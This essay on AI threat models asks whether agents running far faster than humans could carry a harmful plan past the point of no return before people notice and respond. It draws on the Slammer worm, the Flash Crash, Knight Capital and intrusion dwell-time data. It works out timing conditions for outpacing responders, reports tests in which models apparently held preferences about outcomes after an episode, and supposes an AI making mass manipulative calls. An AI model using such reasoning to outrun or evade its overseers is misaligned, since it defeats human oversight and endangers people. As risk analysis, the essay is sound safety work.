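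An agent can stay on course with an assigned job without having an aim of its own. The critic's impression was that models mostly try to carry out their instructions and show little interest in getting more tasks, which they would if they liked completing them. A researcher who had worked on tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed. The tests had removed possible explanations one at a time, and instruction-following or confusion could not explain everything the models did unless they also had some preference about what happened after the episode. If such preferences are common, an agent can have a reason to pursue a plan even if it doesn't fit inside one run.

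### Plans that fit and plans that don't

The household accounts program fits easily in one run. At 100 times human speed, the agent has it ready to sell in 7.2 hours, after filling perhaps a few context windows. The program stays on disk and the agent can rerun the tests, so a poor summary of earlier work does limited damage. The same is true of most digital work that can be checked quickly and needs few outside replies.

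The program's first sale comes 55 hours after the start, so the plan doesn't fit inside an eight-hour run, but it could fit inside one that an operator leaves open over a long weekend. Many plans that look digital also end with a decision by a customer or an official.

The desk hook plan doesn't usefully fit inside one run. A run could formally last the whole 35 days, but an agent at 100 times human speed would work for only about 72 minutes and be a stored log the rest of the time. However fast the agent thought, whether its aim survived would depend on whether the operator reloaded that log unchanged, changed the instructions, or moved the job to a newer model in the meantime, as companies often do.

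Some plans have long waits but don't need the agent again once it has set things going. Ordering a birthday present for delivery next month takes a few minutes, so the agent can finish its part in one run. But an agent would only make such a plan if it cared about something that happens after its run ends, which is the condition a short run was supposed to remove.

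## Speed compared with the people who could respond

An agent's harmful plan has to reach an irreversible point before the people who could stop it have noticed, decided what to do and done it. It doesn't have to be fast by any absolute standard. A burglar who needs forty minutes to empty a house has enough time if the owners are abroad, but not if an alarm brings a guard in ten.

Suppose those three steps take the responders *R* hours in total. The agent's private preparation doesn't count, because nobody can respond to it. If the rest of the plan contains *W* hours of work and *C* hours of waiting, the agent gets there first when:

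*W*/*s* + *C* < *R*, which means *s* > *W*/(*R* − *C*)

If a task takes 20 hours of work at human speed plus 2 hours of waiting, and responders need 8 hours, an agent that works more than about 3.3 times as fast as a human finishes before they can respond. Any extra speed only widens its margin. If the waiting alone took 8 hours, no speed would be enough.

*R* is an external clock too, but unlike a bank's opening hours, it works in the agent's favour.

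### People who hardly move

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch found that when he told people one story about AI going wrong, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. He now often begins with speed. Transistors can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells fire, he says, so a digital mind might one day see people roughly as we see plants or rocks. He then pauses the conversation for thirty seconds to show a slow-motion film, shot from a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. He had tried the comparison on about 30 people, and the half or so who saw the film seemed to spend much longer thinking up their own ways for things to go wrong.

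That suggests the film is persuasive, and commenters then checked its accuracy. One thought ten million times human speed was far too high, since even running a good image-recognition model at 60 frames a second was hard. Another pointed out that the heat from a whole brain's worth of computing has to go somewhere. But the first commenter found 100 times human speed entirely plausible and thought the argument still mostly worked. For 2026, 100 times is a reasonable figure, given Ultrafast's top speed.

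A third commenter calculated that the film slows people down only 26-fold, since it was shot at 1,300 frames a second and apparently played at 50. Critch had said about a hundredfold, but at that rate the train would have stopped in just over a second. The mistake helps his case, because people look almost frozen even at 26 times slower, and the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8 already writes at about 34 times human speed.

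One commenter in the discussion suggested that people could still plot in secret by meeting offline. Another replied by imagining a war in which one side gets only four days a year but has a very secure meeting room. Against a mind 100 times as fast, people would have about four days for every year the mind had, and the secure room wouldn't make up for that.

The speed advantage applies more to decisions than to movement. One commenter noted that moving a drone 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy. So the film is a better guide to what could happen inside computers than on a station platform.

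### Three events at machine speed

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet, at least 75,000 in all. It contained no code to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights.

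Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but this did nothing to limit the spread because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The spread slowed because the worm had overloaded the networks it travelled on, and stopped when there were no machines left to infect.

An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001. Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, which is 2.3 minutes at Slammer's initial rate and ten hours at Code Red's. A one-hour response would therefore have been useless against Slammer but fairly effective against Code Red, provided somebody noticed Code Red while it was still small.

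On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. New York time to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program ignored price and time, according to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts and there were hardly any buyers left. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the exchange's owner, told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

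Individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Understanding the crash took far longer than recovering from it. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, needed three months to analyse the share-trading data alone. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, published their full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the 36-minute crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC charged a trader in Britain with manipulation that it said had contributed to it (CFTC, 2015).

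Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The old code on the eighth kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders, and turned 212 small orders into four million trades.

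Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way as the eighth. Knight eventually stopped the orders manually because it had no automatic control to do so.

| Event | Duration | People's response | What stopped it |
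|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | About 10 minutes to reach 90% of vulnerable machines | Blocking within an hour, too late to limit the spread | Too few machines left to infect |
| Flash Crash, futures | 13 minutes from the start of the selling to the pause | A full explanation after 147 days | An automatic five-second pause |
| Flash Crash, shares | About 20 minutes of extreme prices | Many traders withdrew | Prices recovered as trading returned to normal |
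| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | A failed repair that made things worse | Knight stopped sending orders |

These were simple programs without a plan, and Slammer was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. They are evidence of how slowly people respond to a surprise, but not of how well an agent would use the time.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

All three events were easy to notice, but someone who breaks into a company's network usually tries to stay hidden, which can stretch *R* from minutes to months.

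*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases.

IBM's yearly study gives longer times. The 602 breached organisations in the study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The total of 247 days is the first rise after five years of improvement, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM reports an average and Mandiant a median, so a few very long cases probably explain part of the gap. Neither study can count intrusions that nobody discovered.

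Delays this long leave time for slow plans. The earlier plan, with 120 hours of work and 240 of waiting, takes an agent 15 days at human speed and 10.5 days at ten times human speed. If responders noticed the first step after 14 days and stopped the plan at once, the slower agent would be a day short of finishing, and the faster one would have finished more than three days before that. If containment took another 64 days, both would succeed. With the 122 days for espionage, even a person working office hours might finish the plan, so speed would hardly matter.

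These figures come from organisations that outsiders broke into. A company that runs its own agent could respond much sooner, because it can read the agent's full log and switch off the agent's computer. This only works if a person or program is reading the log.

Attackers have also become quicker by preparing more in advance, which shortens the part of the plan that others can see and doesn't require faster thinking. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second group that does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly has everything ready for the second.

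### Waits as chances to notice

However, when an agent has to wait for replies or deliveries, other people also gain time to respond. A supplier might find an order odd, or a bank clerk might ring the customer. The three events involved no such waits, so they are a poor test of how often people become suspicious. They do show that a warning is of little use if nobody reads or understands it.

Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. Between 8:01 and the opening, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned it, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Slammer's victims had about six months to install Microsoft's 2002 fix for the weakness it used. In the Flash Crash, traders noticed immediately but didn't know whether the prices on their screens were real. Many told the SEC's investigators that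 they stopped trading because they didn't know what was going on.

A plan that involves many people is easier to notice. One of Critch's commenters imagined an AI holding thousands of phone calls at once and giving each person its full attention. Another replied that such mysterious appeals would be badly disguised and would give people a chance to respond. If each person called has one chance in a thousand of alerting the authorities, a thousand calls give a 63% chance that at least one person does. Running more copies of the AI would finish the calls sooner but wouldn't lower that chance. The authorities would still have to believe the report and act on it.

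### Safeguards that act by themselves

Automatic safeguards don't need anyone to notice a problem, and the Flash Crash is the best evidence that they work. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, found that the futures and share markets had fallen almost in step until the safeguard paused futures trading. Futures then stopped falling, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the seller's departure can't explain the recovery. The selling program was still running, and Berman says that it sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering.

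The pause did not depend on anyone diagnosing the problem. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through, which gave buyers time to return. A person can barely read a headline in five seconds, but a mind running at 100 times human speed would get more than eight minutes of thought. A pause therefore also helps a fast opponent if that opponent is free to use the time.

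Regulators have since introduced pauses in stock trading. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a 13% fall in the market stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a 20% fall stops trading until the next day.

Knight's account for the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes. At a steady rate, it would have passed the limit in under a second. Moore and colleagues drew the same lesson from Slammer, concluding that defences against worms that fast had to be automatic.

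However, a safeguard reacts only to what its designers chose to measure. Knight capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap did not cover the 212 orders that caused the trouble. Safeguards can also work against each other. Before the Flash Crash, many trading firms had built their own automatic pauses, which took effect at different times. With so many buyers gone as firms paused, shares in Procter & Gamble went from a 23% loss to a 36% loss in about a minute.

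### Equally fast defenders

Defenders can use fast AI too, and how fast it has to be depends on the contest. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* points out that a share trader who is slower by a nanosecond may lose most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera may beat you every time at rock-paper-scissors, because it sees your move before making its own. Defenders against Slammer would have had more time. If the worm began on one machine, it would have reached only about 130 in the first minute, so a defender that could recognise and block it everywhere within that minute would have prevented nearly all the infections.

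But speed alone doesn't make a machine a defender, and none of the fast machines trading in the Flash Crash had the job of stopping it. In the crash, 17 high-frequency trading firms made 40–50% of the share trades by value. Berman found no sign that they had caused the fall directly, but their programs became net sellers as prices dropped. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders in the futures market didn't change their behaviour when prices fell.

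IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 50% of breached organisations use AI agents to hunt for intruders or respond to them, but only 18% use them to find and manage weaknesses beforehand. The second figure may deserve more attention, since Slammer's victims had half a year to install a fix. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively saved an average of $1.93 million per breach, and SecureWorld says they also found and contained breaches faster. AI probably accounts for only part of the difference, because IBM sells security software and companies with good security teams may buy more AI.

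A fast defender would have had its easiest job at Knight. An agent that read every internal email could have flagged the fault at 8:01, with 89 minutes to spare. It could also have repeated the staff's mistake of removing the wrong code, only faster. Knight had no clear rules for when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Before an agent could have done so, somebody at Knight would have had to decide that a program was allowed to cut off the firm's trading based on an email.
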